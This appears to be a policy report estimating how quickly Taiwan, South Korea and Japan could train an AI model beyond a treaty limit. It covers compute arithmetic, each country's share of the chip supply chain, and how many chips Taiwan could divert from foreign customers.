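# AI breakout capacity of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

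## What AI breakout means and how it is measured

AI breakout capacity is a state's ability to train, at short notice, an AI model more powerful than an international agreement allows. It depends on chips, electric power, skilled people and freedom of action, which suppliers and allies could limit. No agreement limiting AI development is in force, but researchers have drafted some. As in nuclear arms control, a member of any such agreement might leave or cheat.

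Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory used alongside them, and Japan makes many of the materials and machines needed to produce both. Yet none of the three has a developer at the AI frontier. Their factories suggest that their breakout time would be very short, but their lack of frontier labs suggests that it would be long. Judging which is closer to the truth requires a few definitions and a little arithmetic to trace how factory output becomes a trained model.

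### From uranium to AI

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, once it had decided to. The 2015 deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited the country's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and its stock of enriched material, with the aim of keeping its breakout time to at least a year. That would give inspectors time to detect an attempt to build a bomb and governments time to respond. The deal did not last, because the United States left it in 2018, but breakout time remained in use as a measure.

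Some proposals for pausing AI now borrow the idea. They would set the limit on permitted AI well below a dangerous model, so that a skilled and well-funded team would still need a year or more to get from one to the other. For a state under such an agreement, breakout time is the time from its decision to leave or breach the agreement to its having a trained model beyond the agreed limit. Anything useful the state did legally before that decision shortens its breakout time, even if it spent years building data centres and hiring researchers for ordinary commercial reasons.

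Detection time is the time from the first breach until the other parties know of it with enough confidence to act. An agreement protects them only if breakout takes longer than detection and response together. Suppose breakout takes ten months and sanctions take effect three months after detection. If inspectors notice the breach after one month, the sanctions take effect six months before the model is finished. If inspectors need nine months, the sanctions come two months too late. Detection time also depends on how a state breaks out. A government that openly seized chips bound for foreign customers would be detected on the first day, whereas a hidden data centre might run for some time before others found out.

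The nuclear comparison is inexact in places. A strong AI model helps its developers write code and run experiments for the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up work on the other half. Chips can also start training another model as soon as they finish one, while a bomb uses up its uranium. And no state starts from nothing, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and train it further. An agreement can stop new releases, but it can hardly remove the copies people have already downloaded.

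### A moving frontier and a fixed limit

Catching up with the leading developers while they keep advancing is much harder than passing a limit at which they have stopped. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, which keeps public databases of AI chips, models and data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although data on closed models are thin after early 2025. If that pace held and a state took two years to prepare a run the size of today's largest, the largest runs would by then be 16 to 25 times bigger.

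If an international agreement halts AI development, the level that a country trying to catch up must reach stops rising. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such an agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It suggests that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would last until the next closest actor caught up, likely a couple of years. These are rough estimates, and the draft does not name the next actor. Chip-making states with money and universities are obvious candidates, which is a good part of the reason this report covers Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

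The draft defines its limits in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This ceiling is low compared with existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. A state could therefore breach the agreement by repeating a run that companies had already completed by 2025. If a treaty instead froze AI at the present frontier, the limit would be far higher, and the same state with the same chips would need much longer to break out. A breakout estimate is therefore nearly meaningless unless the limit is stated.

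### Counting chips

An AI chip is a processor, including its memory, built for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of total computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip first sold in 2022, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

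The sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* convert chips into H100-equivalents. Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, in the early months of 2022, and the dataset counts them as about 47,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.32 each. The H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for China, counts as 0.15. Newer chips count for more than one H100. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts these as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each.

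H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed and ignore memory and the links between chips, which matter most when a finished model is serving users. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold between 2025 and 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For training, H100-equivalents work well enough if one adjusts for utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that chips deliver in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

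### Two formulas

The length of a training run follows from these quantities:

Training time = compute required ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a state wants to train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations, and it has 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so training takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take ten times as long, or about nine and a half months.

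Before training can start, the state needs the chips, a building with enough power to run them, and a team that knows how to train a large model. It can pursue all three at once, so only the slowest holds it up:

Breakout time = the longest of (wait for chips, wait for a powered building, wait for a team) + training time

Suppose a state needs four months to get chips, twelve to get a powered building and six to assemble a team, and works on all three at the same time. With one month of training, breakout takes thirteen months. If the state owned a chip factory and got its chips immediately, breakout would still take thirteen months, because the chips would sit unused until the building was ready. If instead it could get a powered building in three months, the team would become the bottleneck and breakout would fall to seven months. A domestic chip industry therefore shortens breakout only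 when getting chips would otherwise take longer than both the building and the team.

The formula is crude because a state could begin training on part of its fleet while the rest arrived, and because the size of the building depends on the number of chips. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 would need about 110 megawatts. Developing a model also takes more compute than the final training run. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into research and experiments rather than final training runs. A new team would also have to run many such experiments, or rely on published methods and open-weight models.

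The first formula implies that the invented fleet would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours. If a state already had a data centre of that size and a competent team to run it, its breakout time under so low a limit would be little more than the time needed to expel the inspectors. This explains another clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. With faster 8-bit arithmetic and the 50% utilisation that the draft assumes in its cost estimates, they would need about two years.

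### Output and installed compute

Installed compute means the AI chips already running in data centres on a country's territory. The gap between this and the country's chip output is very wide, above all for Taiwan. A processor made in Taiwan and shipped to a data centre in Texas adds to American installed compute, not to Taiwan's.

Even for buyers with buildings ready, chips take time to become useful. Chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but only about 12 to 16 million were operating. The range reflects an assumed delay of one or two quarters between sale and use. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning revenue from chips after delivery, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. A government building its first large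 cluster at short notice would probably be slower than an experienced operator with power already connected.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of all the capacity sold by that December was sold during the year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom's TPU shipments for the third quarter of 2026 alone exceeded the median estimate of all the compute OpenAI was using nine months earlier. If a state could keep what its factories make, a few months of production would therefore matter more to it than years of past purchases.

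### The present scale

The compute that leading developers use gives a sense of what "frontier" means in chips. Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and the running of finished models:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
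| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A state breaking out would not need to match these totals. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving around a billion users, which a secret or hurried national project would not have to do. But the figures are a year old. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests another fourfold rise in computing power, to something like 7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI.

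Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. In an older Epoch AI count, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of known GPU clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. The last column of the table shows the remaining share.

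| What the estimate counts | United States | China | All other countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together hold less than the 18%, probably much less, because that share also covers Europe, India, the Gulf states, South-East Asia and the rest of the world. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 18% is 3.6 million. A single country would have needed nearly half of that to match OpenAI's fleet at the time. Japan probably had far less, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists it with Britain and Germany as a traditional supercomputing power that now plays a marginal role in AI.

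All these shares are estimates, and China's are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in the cluster data as lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, with a median estimate from Epoch AI of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The shares also depend on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Location matters more for breakout, because a government can send police to a data centre on its own soil even if an American cloud company owns every chip in it, but can't do the same for chips that its own companies own or rent abroad.

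## Which parts of an AI chip each state makes

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each help make AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which reached its first customers in late 2026. Rubin contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces them on its 3-nanometre process. The name refers to a generation of technology and no longer to a real length on the chip. Rubin has room for eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the dies, according to Wccftech. The memory holds 288 gigabytes and delivers 22 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

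NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain for Rubin systems, and 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone. Far fewer companies can do the steps that turn blank silicon into a working chip.

### The logic die

A logic die starts as part of a silicon wafer, a polished disc 300 millimetres across. Wafer makers melt very pure silicon, pull a single large crystal from it over several days, and slice the crystal into discs. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers. GlobalWafers in Taiwan, SK Siltron in South Korea and Siltronic in Germany make most of the rest.

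At TSMC's factory, or fab, a coater-developer spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the wafer. A lithography machine then projects a circuit pattern onto the resist with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the coater-developer washes away the unwanted resist. Etching machines cut into the wafer where the resist is gone, and deposition machines add thin films of metal or insulator. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times with different patterns, using older, non-EUV lithography for the coarser layers. The whole sequence takes about three months, although each exposure takes less than a minute.

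Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Japan is strongest in the steps just before and after exposure. Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, supply around 90% of the world's photoresist. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron commissioned, puts the company's share of the coater-developer market at 91% in 2025. Its share in dry etching was only 23%, down almost a percentage point from the year before. American companies, chiefly Lam Research and Applied Materials, lead in etching and deposition.

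Each Rubin die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a wafer holds about 60 of them. Epoch AI puts the typical yield, the share of dies that work, at 50% to 85% on advanced processes, and yields fall as dies get bigger. If 60% worked, one wafer would give 36 good dies, enough for 18 GPUs.

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90%. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make nearly all the others. TSMC's share is slightly larger than Taiwan's because the company also makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona, where Taiwan's police have no authority.

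### Memory, packaging and servers

HBM comes from different fabs. Each stack is made of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with thousands of tiny wires running vertically through them. Rubin's 288 gigabytes are split across eight stacks of 36 gigabytes each. Going from a blank wafer to a tested stack takes roughly half a year. According to CNAS, HBM also needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM.

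Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* gives estimates of their revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026. SK hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. (The total exceeds 100% because of rounding.) The two South Korean companies therefore had about 83% between them, up from 79% in the first quarter. These shares reflect where each company is based, not where the memory is made. Micron makes much of its DRAM in Japan and Taiwan, so some of the HBM counted as American starts out there. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the base die for SK hynix's newest stacks, which is the bottom layer that controls data moving in and out.

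Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and the memory into one chip. In its version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC sets the dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate. Rubin uses a variant called CoWoS-L, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. A failed package wastes the dies and memory already attached to it. The simpler variant, CoWoS-S, succeeds 95% to 99% of the time by Epoch AI's estimate, and CoWoS-L somewhat less often.

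The substrate is a small, dense circuit board that connects the chip to the rest of the server. It consists of alternating layers of copper and an insulating sheet called build-up film. The Japanese company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of this film. Substrate makers include Ibiden and Shinko in Japan; Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan; and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. Taiwanese companies do most of the chip testing, including King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), which tests chips for Nvidia. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the test equipment.

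Epoch AI estimates that testing a finished wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more. The wafer spends three months in the fab before that, so a chip takes between five and six months from blank wafer to delivery. A state that ordered extra wafers on the day it broke out would wait that long for chips from them, although chips already in production would arrive sooner.

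Taiwanese companies do most of the last step, which is assembling the chips into servers and the servers into racks. NVIDIA names Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec among its manufacturing partners. The standard Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. More than a million rack components for Rubin systems, from 25 factory sites, come together in Taiwan. But assembly is probably the easiest step to move. These companies also have plants in Mexico and the United States, and American firms such as Dell and Supermicro build servers too.

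### Epoch AI's component study

To find out which part limits the number of AI chips, Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging went to the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025. Companies don't publish how much of each part these designers' chips used or how much the industry produced, so Epoch AI estimated both.

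For logic, the study started from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90% of the market, world output was about 445,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis put TSMC's output that quarter slightly lower, at 385,000. The study counted wafers from the 3- to 5-nanometre generations and arrived at a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for chips produced in 2025.

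Packaging was harder to estimate because TSMC doesn't disclose its capacity. Epoch AI interpolated linearly between analysts' estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. It then shifted the year it was measuring eight weeks earlier, because chips are packaged about eight weeks before they ship, and got a total of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's estimates that the world market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

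For the other number in the division, Epoch AI multiplied its own estimates of chip sales by the silicon, memory and packaging that each type of chip needs, with an allowance for defects. It also counted chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, because these had already used up wafers, memory and packaging. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 unsold H200s, an older GPU, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times, drawing prices, yields and delays at random from plausible ranges, and took the median.

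The four designers used over 90% of the packaging and HBM but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. Epoch AI's companion dataset, which assumes a shorter delay for logic, gives about 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The inputs are uncertain, especially the packaging capacity and the number of chips, which Epoch AI infers from revenue, but no plausible error is large enough to explain the difference between 12% and 90%.

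To double their supply of logic dies, the designers would have had to raise their share of wafers from 12% to 24%, which would have taken about 14% of everyone else's wafers. Phone makers would have objected, but AI companies could outbid them. The designers already had 90% of packaging, so taking all the rest would have gained them only 11% more, and the same was true of HBM. Any larger increase in either had to wait for new production lines.

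Changes in AI chips' share of a component's supply are better evidence of a shortage than a high share alone. AI chips use most of the world's HBM because hardly anything else needs it, and they would do so even in a glut. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025, then 83% to 86% for the rest of the year as TSMC added lines. Packaging was therefore the limit at first, but that constraint then eased.

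The four designers used about two-thirds of HBM supply in 2024 and nearly all of it by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to American export controls and to American designers' move to chips with far more memory. The controls shut out Chinese buyers, who had bought an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM from Samsung in December 2024 alone. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its B300 has 288. All three suppliers were effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13% or 14%.

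### What changed in 2026

By 2026, logic was becoming a bottleneck, as packaging and memory had been in 2025. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers among the new shortages, together with memory. According to its figures, as reported by the blog ksinq (2026), AI customers will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These percentages aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which also covers the 5-nanometre generation. By outbidding everyone else, AI customers could gain two-thirds more wafers at a 60% share, but only about 16% more at 86%.

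CNAS reached a similar view in May 2026, calling logic wafers and memory the tightest constraints. Utilisation of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines rose from about 70% in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of that year, partly because the company postponed maintenance. Its 2-nanometre capacity was booked through 2028.

It is less clear whether packaging is still a limit, because capacity has grown very fast. Capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI estimates 90,000 to 110,000, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates 130,000, and Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates 140,000. Creative Strategies also reports that Nvidia has secured roughly half of the 2026 output. AsiaAI.FYI expects capacity to reach 260,000 wafers a month by 2028.

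CNAS thought in May that the packaging shortage was easing, though it also reported that a lack of CoWoS had led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described all three as still in short supply. Most likely, demand has kept up with the new packaging lines and packaging has become one of several tight steps.

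The main change in memory in 2026 is the move to HBM4, the new generation that Rubin uses. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*, expected the market to switch over in the second half of the year. Demand is growing fast. The total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has been growing 4- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. 권 (2026), in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*, reports that SK hynix is now discussing orders for more HBM4 equipment. Most of the equipment is for packaging and testing the stacks and should be running in the first half of 2027.

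Nvidia said in November that it had begun supplying Rubin racks to customers, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 '루빈' 전환에 삼성·하닉 성장 기회…중국 규제는 변수*. The same week, 이 (2026), in *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지*, relayed reports that large-volume shipments had slipped to the first half of 2027. Some in the industry blamed HBM supply, and others blamed poor yields of the substrate, a circuit board that accounts for a small part of the chip's cost.

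For a state considering breakout, the time needed to expand each step matters as much as today's shortage. Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). New logic fabs take two to four years by CNAS's estimate, and memory fabs also take years. A government in a hurry could redirect its factories' existing output but do little to increase it.

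### Market share and substitutes

Market share shows what customers buy now, but little about what they could do if a supplier disappeared. That depends on whether anyone else makes the same product, in which country, and with how much spare capacity. Four of Japan's and South Korea's strongest market positions look rather different when these factors are considered.

Japan's 90% share of photoresist is split among several competing companies, so a fab that loses one supplier can turn to another. If all of Japan stopped selling, the fab would have far fewer alternatives, but still some. Dongjin Semichem in South Korea makes EUV photoresist that Samsung has used since 2022, and American companies make resists too. Switching is slow because engineers tune the whole process to a particular resist and must test any replacement on real wafers. Japan's position is therefore very strong for months,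 but probably weaker over several years.

Tokyo Electron's 91% share of coater-developers is a narrower strength because it belongs to one company. Komachine, a trade directory, lists its share of the machines used with EUV as 100%. A directory is weak evidence, but a near-monopoly is believable given the overall share. However, coater-developers last for years, so a fab that could no longer buy new ones would keep using those it had while its spare parts lasted. It would first lose its ability to expand.

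Build-up film comes closest to having no substitute. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes well over nine-tenths of it, and Sekisui Chemical, which sells a rival film, is also Japanese. Fabs can keep using an old machine, but they need a steady supply of film because every new substrate uses some up. Substrates are already so scarce that buyers are signing contracts for several years ahead, according to Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power*. The film is not especially expensive, and a rival could presumably learn to make it, but substrate makers would need time to trust the new film because large AI packages tolerate very few defects.

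South Korea's strong position in HBM depends on a shortage. Micron's memory is a good substitute, and chip designers already use it, but Micron has none to spare. If South Korean output vanished, the remaining supply would cover fewer than one in five of the chips now in production. Some chips don't need HBM, such as the Groq processors that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin, but these are for running finished models and are of little use for training new ones. South Korea's position would weaken if Micron or a Chinese company built enough capacity.

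None of the three states makes an AI chip on its own. Japan could delay substrate makers worldwide by withholding film, but it would still have no advanced logic dies to put on the substrates. Taiwan covers the most consecutive steps, from logic die to finished rack, but it depends on South Korea for most of its HBM, on Japan for photoresist and film, and on the Netherlands for EUV machines. Chip design, which comes before these steps, is mostly American. The table shows each state's role in each step, with the latest shares where good estimates exist.

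| Step | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Some (GlobalWafers) | Some (SK Siltron) | About half | Germany |
| Photoresist | Little | Some (Dongjin Semichem) | About 90% | Some in the United States |
| Coater-developers | Little | Little | 91% (Tokyo Electron) | Little |
| EUV machines | None | None | None | All from the Netherlands (ASML) |
| Etching and deposition machines | Little | Some | 23% of dry etching | The United States leads |
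| Advanced logic dies | Most of TSMC's roughly 90% | Some (Samsung) | None in volume | Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab |
| HBM | Some of Micron's production | About 83% by company | Some of Micron's production | Micron is American, with 18% |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | Nearly all (TSMC) | Some | Little, but supplies tools and materials | Some in the United States |
| Build-up film | Little | Little | Nearly all (Ajinomoto) | Little |
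| Substrates | Large (Unimicron, Kinsus, Nan Ya PCB) | Some (Samsung Electro-Mechanics) | Large (Ibiden, Shinko) | Some in Austria |
| Testing | Large (KYEC and others) | Mostly its own memory | Makes test machines (Advantest) | Test machines from the United States |
| Server assembly | Most, by company | Little | Little | Plants in Mexico and the United States |

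## Whether a state could keep the chips it makes for foreign customers

Taiwanese companies make the logic dies, attach the memory and build most of the servers, so Taiwan's government could in principle refuse to let the finished servers leave. This would be diversion, in which a state takes chips made on its territory for foreign customers and uses them itself. If whoever hosts the factories controls the chips, Taiwan already has access to more computing power than any AI developer does.

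Taiwan could probably take possession of several million H100-equivalents within a day, but it could use only a small fraction of them soon, and the supply of new ones would run out within months.

### Legal authority

A state would need little new law to stop exports. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act lets the government suspend them for reasons including national security and shortages at home. A suspension would keep the chips in Taiwan without changing who owns them.

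Using them is a bigger step, because most belong to American companies. Nvidia owns its chips once TSMC hands over the logic dies. Google and Amazon hold no stock of finished chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, so a government would take theirs from manufacturing partners such as Broadcom. Most final buyers are American too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

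Taiwan's president can issue an emergency decree, with the cabinet's agreement, to avert an imminent danger to the state. The president must submit the decree to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if the legislature refuses to ratify it. Opposition parties have held a majority in the legislature since 2024. Once the president has ordered mobilisation, a separate defence law allows the government to requisition goods and factories. Taiwan has taken similar steps in peacetime on a small scale. In January 2020 it banned the export of surgical masks and then requisitioned its mask factories' entire output under its law on infectious diseases.

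South Korea and Japan have less legal room to keep the chips. Both constitutions allow the state to take private property for public use if it pays compensation, but their main requisition powers are tied to war or military emergency. None of these laws was written for a breach of an AI agreement. A determined government with a legislative majority could pass a new one in weeks, though every customer would learn from the debate that it should move its goods.

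### How many chips are in Taiwan at one time

No company or government publishes a count of the AI chips in Taiwan on a given day. This report's estimate combines published figures with several guesses, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

It relies on the rule that the number of chips at any stage of production equals weekly output multiplied by the number of weeks a chip spends at that stage.

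The low case counts only Broadcom and Nvidia. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October. If GPUs brought in 70% of that and sold for $50,000 each, Nvidia sold about 1.6 million. The 70% is the bottom of the range in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component study, and $50,000 is roughly the price in Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China*. If all these GPUs were B300s, which have about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, they come to 4 million H100-equivalents, for a total of 6 million from the two suppliers. The true figure is probably higher, because this count leaves out Amazon and AMD, and some of Nvidia's GPUs were Rubins, which are much faster than the B300. Rubin systems brought in $20 billion that quarter (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's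 revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

The high case starts from Epoch AI's world totals. Chip companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which implies about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei, whose chips no longer come through Taiwan, accounted for about 530,000 of the 2025 total (You, Somala and Edelman 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Removing the same share from the third-quarter figure leaves about 8.5 million. Weekly output is therefore between about 460,000 and 650,000 H100-equivalents.

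**Chips in packaging.** The low case assumes that packaging and testing take six weeks, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and that 90% of packaging is done in Taiwan. The high case assumes ten weeks, the top of the range, and that all packaging is done in Taiwan. These chips have their memory attached or nearby, because HBM must arrive before packaging starts.

**Finished chips that Nvidia hasn't sold.** Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026, according to *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026). Raw materials and half-made products accounted for 78%, up from 42% a year earlier, so finished goods were worth only about $7 billion. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, which is around $6,000 for a B200, the model before the B300 (You et al.). The high case assumes that each chip cost $6,000, that 80% of the finished goods are GPUs,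 and that three-quarters of those GPUs are in Taiwan. The low case assumes that each chip cost $9,000, because newer chips carry more memory at higher prices, that 70% of the finished goods are GPUs, and that a quarter of those GPUs are in Taiwan. Both location shares are guesses, because Nvidia doesn't disclose where it keeps its stock.

**Chips in server plants.** A chip can count as sold and still be in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Customs data give a rough idea of how many servers come from Taiwanese plants. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, Taiwan supplied about 49% of American imports in the categories that cover AI servers and their parts in the second quarter of 2025, up from 27% in January 2023.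 Those categories also include ordinary computers, and they miss servers assembled inside the United States. Taiwan's exports kept rising after that, but Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are also expanding in the United States and Mexico. The low case has 40% of chips passing through Taiwanese server plants and the high case has 60%, with guessed stays of two and four weeks respectively.

| Stage, in millions of H100-equivalents | Low case | High case | What the chips still need |
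|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's unsold finished chips | 0.3 | 1.7 | Servers, network, site |
| Chips in server plants | 0.4 | 1.6 | Network, site |
| Chips in packaging and testing | 2.5 | 6.5 | Up to ten weeks' work, then servers, network, site |
| **Total with memory** | **3.2** | **9.8** | |
| Logic dies waiting for packaging | 0.4 | 2.6 | Memory and everything after it |
| Wafers still in the fab | 5.4 | 8.5 | Up to three months' work, then memory and everything after it |

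Nvidia's accounts partly check the packaging row, the largest part of the total. Nvidia had about 1.7 to 4 million H100-equivalents in packaging if 50% to 70% of its unfinished inventory was work in process and the rest was raw materials, and if 70% of that work had reached packaging, as Epoch AI assumed for January 2026. Nvidia's two-thirds share of the packaging row would be similar, at 1.7 to 4.4 million. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because the two methods share some assumptions about chip speed.

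Even the low total is nearly twice the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But only 0.7 million of it is finished chips, which are the easiest to move; chips halfway through packaging are hard to move. A rack of 72 GPUs weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so a large cargo plane could carry around 70 racks. In the low case, about 55 flights could take all the finished chips out of Taiwan, so a government that wanted to keep them would have to act without warning.

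### What a seized chip needs

A GPU that has just passed testing can't train a model by itself. It has to be mounted on a board with power regulators and a cooling plate, and the board has to go into a rack with ordinary processors, switches and pumps. Taiwan is better placed to do this than any other country, since its companies do this work every day and have the boards in stock. The government would still need their cooperation, and Foxconn and Quanta could lose plants and customers abroad if they helped.

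Custom chips would be harder to use. Google's TPUs are built for Google's own racks, which use unusual optical switches and low-level software that Google controls. Amazon's Trainium chips are similar. Taiwanese engineers know the hardware well because they assemble it, but running a large cluster of TPUs without Google's help would take at least months of extra work. Without the TPUs, the low total falls from 3.2 million to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

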